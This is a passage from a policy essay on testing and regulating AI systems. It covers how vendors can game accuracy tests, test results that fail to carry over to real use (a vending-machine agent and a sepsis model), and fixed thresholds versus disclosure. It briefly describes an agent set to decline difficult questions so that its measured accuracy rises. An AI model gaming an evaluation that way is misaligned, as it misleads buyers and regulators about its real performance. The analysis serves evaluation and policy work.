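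Keeping the questions secret removes only some of a vendor's opportunities to game an accuracy test. Suppose a city requires 92% accuracy on 300 random questions. An agent with a true accuracy of 90% has about a 14% chance of passing by luck. If the vendor can submit five equally good versions, each tested on new questions, the chance that at least one passes is about 54%. The city can guard against this by limiting resubmissions, publishing every attempt and confirming a pass on a second sample. A vendor could also raise accuracy by having the agent decline difficult questions, so test results should include the share of questions answered beside the accuracy.

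Tests run honestly can also mislead if their cases differ from those the system meets in use. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which an agent ran a vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. The goods and the task were similar, but the customers were different and tried different tricks.

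Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 cases in which good test results didn't carry over to real use. One involves a widely used hospital model for predicting sepsis. It had strong results in the developer's validation, but it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. They chose the cases to illustrate the problem, so the collection doesn't show how often it occurs. Still, the cases give buyers a reason to insist on a pilot with their own users, as Tabassi and colleagues recommend.

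### Fixed thresholds or disclosure

A fixed threshold gives inspectors a standard to enforce and stops a company from deciding what is acceptable after it has seen its results. It also helps buyers who can't judge the evidence themselves. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, found that New York's court rules and legal guidance expect lawyers to understand the limits of their AI tools, although nobody has published the error rates they would need. The institutions rely on training, checklists and human review instead. Some legal aid programmes are told to track error rates, but they have little money for this work. If vendors had to meet a required minimum and pay for an independent test, the burden would move to them.

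The case for disclosure without a threshold is that one number rarely suits every use. An accuracy of 90% might be fine for suggesting which form to fill in but unacceptable for calculating a drug dose. CHAI had difficulty finding supported thresholds even within healthcare, which suggests that a legislator who picked one today would often be guessing. Under a threshold such as the four-fifths rule, small employers can also be penalized for chance results, and large differences can pass if they fall on the right side of the line. If results are published, each buyer can apply a standard suited to its own risks, and researchers can compare results across products.

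Disclosure works only if companies publish their figures and readers can interpret them. Publication has been a problem under Local Law 144. Figures declared under Article 15 could be hard to interpret, because two providers could both declare "95% accuracy" after counting different errors on different cases. Regulators could standardise the method before setting a required score, by requiring a random sample of real cases, a written definition of an error, results for each group, sample sizes and uncertainty intervals. Each organisation would then set and publish its own threshold before testing. Legal minimums seem easiest to justify for serious, clearly defined errors, such as telling an eligible person not to claim a benefit, because people can agree that these are harmful without agreeing on what a perfect answer would be.
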